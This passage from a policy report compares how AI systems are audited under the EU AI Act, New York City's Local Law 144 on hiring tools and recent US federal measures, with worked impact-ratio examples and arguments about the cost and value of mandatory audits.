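Providers of most Annex III systems may do their own conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, examines its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. This is a first-party audit. It is more structured than the attestations Ontario accepted from scribe vendors, because the provider must keep documents that an authority can inspect, but no outsider has to look at them before the product goes on sale.

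The Act limits outside assessment at first because, according to the preamble, professional certifiers have experience mainly with product safety. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones currently need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless the provider applies official standards that cover the requirements. The Commission can extend outside assessment to other Annex III systems later.

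That exception could matter for Germany's dialect software. The software categorizes people by their voices, so a lawyer could argue that it is a biometric system that infers a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin. If the argument succeeded and no suitable standard existed, a new system of this kind would need an outside assessment. For asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority would carry out the assessment instead of a private firm. If the software falls only under the migration category, self-assessment is enough.

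Notified bodies must be independent of the provider, but the provider normally chooses and pays them. There are also too few of them. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, the 2026 amendments allow some bodies that already assess products such as medical devices to assess high-risk AI in those products before they are designated under the AI Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the amendments, notes that each designation will now list the types of AI system that a body may assess. A hospital should check that the list covers language systems, since expertise in medical scanners is little help in assessing whether software transcribes drug names correctly.

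Authorities can also examine a system after it goes on sale. A national equality body, for example, can ask for the documentation of a hiring tool. If that isn't enough to show whether the tool discriminates, the body can ask the market authority to organise a test. This is the closest the Act comes to a public auditor for language systems. The value of this power will depend on how many tests the authorities can afford.

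#### What the public can look up

Providers must register most Annex III systems in an EU database. The public entry for a hiring tool names the provider and describes the tool's purpose, the information it uses and, in outline, how it works. It also includes the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. Those instructions must state the accuracy users can expect, so a rejected applicant may be able to find an error rate. But the figure will be the provider's own, and the entry needn't include test data, item-level results or an error log. Public authorities that use such a system must register too, but private employers need not, so the database won't show which companies use it to screen CVs.

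Providers that exempt themselves must also register. The Commission had proposed dropping this duty, but the final amendments keep it but require fewer details. The provider must write down its reasons for the exemption before selling the system, and a national authority can ask to see them.

Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a separate section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Even there, providers do not have to describe the input data or how the system works, or upload the instructions for use. An applicant's lawyer therefore can't use the database to find out how accurate dialect software is, or even that it exists. Police may have good reasons to hide how they investigate, but applicants already know that they are describing a picture over the phone, and publishing an error rate for each dialect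 would not help anyone fake an accent.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, is one of the few laws that require an independent audit of software used on individuals. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The auditor can't have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and can't work for or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the employer or vendor hires and pays the auditor.

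The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool passes 90 of 300 men (30%) and 48 of 200 women (24%), the impact ratio for women is 0.24 / 0.30, or 0.80. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median score for all applicants.

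The combinations of sex and race matter because gaps between them can cancel out in the totals. In this invented example, the tool passes 44% of men and 44% of women, and 44% of Black and 44% of white applicants, so the ratios for sex and for race are all 1.00.

| Group | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 300 | 150 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White men | 300 | 150 | 50% | 1.00 |
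| Black men | 200 | 70 | 35% | 0.70 |
| White women | 200 | 70 | 35% | 0.70 |

The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown. It must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law sets no minimum ratio. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination, but an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool.

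An impact ratio does not measure accuracy. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1.00 in a large sample, although it would often reject good candidates. The law also leaves out age and disability, so a lawful bias audit may not show that a video interview tool mis-transcribes people with aphasia and rejects them. An auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but the report must still give the group's size and selection rate.

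#### Have employers complied?

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and doesn't have to publish its reasoning. The researchers call the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it.

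In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of New York City's enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three quarters of the calls did not reach the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

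Those 17 were only potential violations, but a few borderline cases can't explain so large a gap. The small number of complaints is also weak evidence that employers complied, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that the law's scope appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. A better law would require employers that use any screening software to publish an audit or state why they don't need one. Investigators could then check those reasons.

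### The US federal government

In March 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk AI where needed. Its *AI Accountability Policy Report* also proposed guidelines for auditors and national registers of high-risk systems, incidents and audits. These measures would have covered a hospital's AI scribe as well as a frontier model, but Congress did not enact them.

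The federal government's main step in 2026 was a voluntary agreement about frontier models. On 29 September, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of its wording. Each company promises four layers of control:

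1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.

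Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, points out that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

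The companies choose their own auditors under the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help a developer design its controls and then audit them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the accord does lack these rules. In the third layer, the auditor checks only whether controls work as intended, so a company whose controls are designed to do little could pass.

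The government's own criteria are not public either. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* reports that the White House has finished a framework for evaluating advanced models but plans to show it only to a handful of large companies. Without access to the framework, outsiders can't check whether a model meets it.

Congress has several bills that would go further. They differ in whether they cover high-risk uses or only the most capable models.

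| Measure | What it covers | Outside assessment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA report (2024) | High-risk models and systems | Recommended where needed | No legal force |
| White House accord (2026) | Frontier models of six companies | By an auditor the company chooses | Voluntary |
| AI Civil Rights Act | Algorithms used in decisions about jobs, health care, education and similar matters | By an independent auditor, if a first check finds that harm is plausible | Bill |
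| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | By a programme at the Department of Energy | Bill |
| VET AI Act | AI systems in general | Voluntary guidelines for auditors | Bill |

Of the three bills, the AI Civil Rights Act would do the most for people harmed by a hiring tool or a benefits classifier. The Risk Evaluation Act would cover these tools only indirectly, by testing the large model they are built on. All three bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, unless it passes them first. State laws offer little more for now. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any.

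### The case against mandatory audits

Some critics say that auditing methods are too immature for the law to require them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports outside assessment in principle but calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. The EU's delay shows what can happen when a law depends on unfinished standards. This objection is strong against a pass mark for deception in frontier models, but much weaker against a count of wrong drugs in medical notes, where experts can compare the note with the recording. A regulator could begin by requiring vendors to publish results under a common marking guide, then set a pass mark once it has seen how products perform.

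Cost is a more practical problem. At C$50 a note, checking 500 notes costs C$25,000. A vendor with 5,000 client clinics can recover that by charging them C$5 each, but a vendor with 50 would have to charge C$500 each. Desai warns that audits too expensive for small firms would leave gaps across the market. The EU has responded by simplifying documentation and reducing penalties for smaller companies.

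It is sensible to give small vendors lighter paperwork, but auditors should not check a smaller sample of their notes, because a wrong drug in a note is just as dangerous when the vendor is small. A levy based on use would spread the cost of audits more fairly. At two cents per consultation, a vendor whose scribe handled 10,000 consultations a year would pay C$200, however many notes the auditor checked.

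An audit can also do harm by making people trust a bad product. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a poorly designed audit system could protect AI companies more than the public. Desai points out that customers may mistake a favourable but narrow report for a general endorsement. This mistake is easy to make with New York's bias audits, because a company could advertise that its tool "passed an independent audit" even though the law sets no pass mark and the auditor never measured accuracy.

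Abolishing the audits would not remove that risk, because vendors would still advertise their own figures, as LexisNexis did when it promised "hallucination-free" citations. The law could instead require a company that mentions an audit in an advertisement to include a link to the full report and a statement of what the auditor tested and left out.
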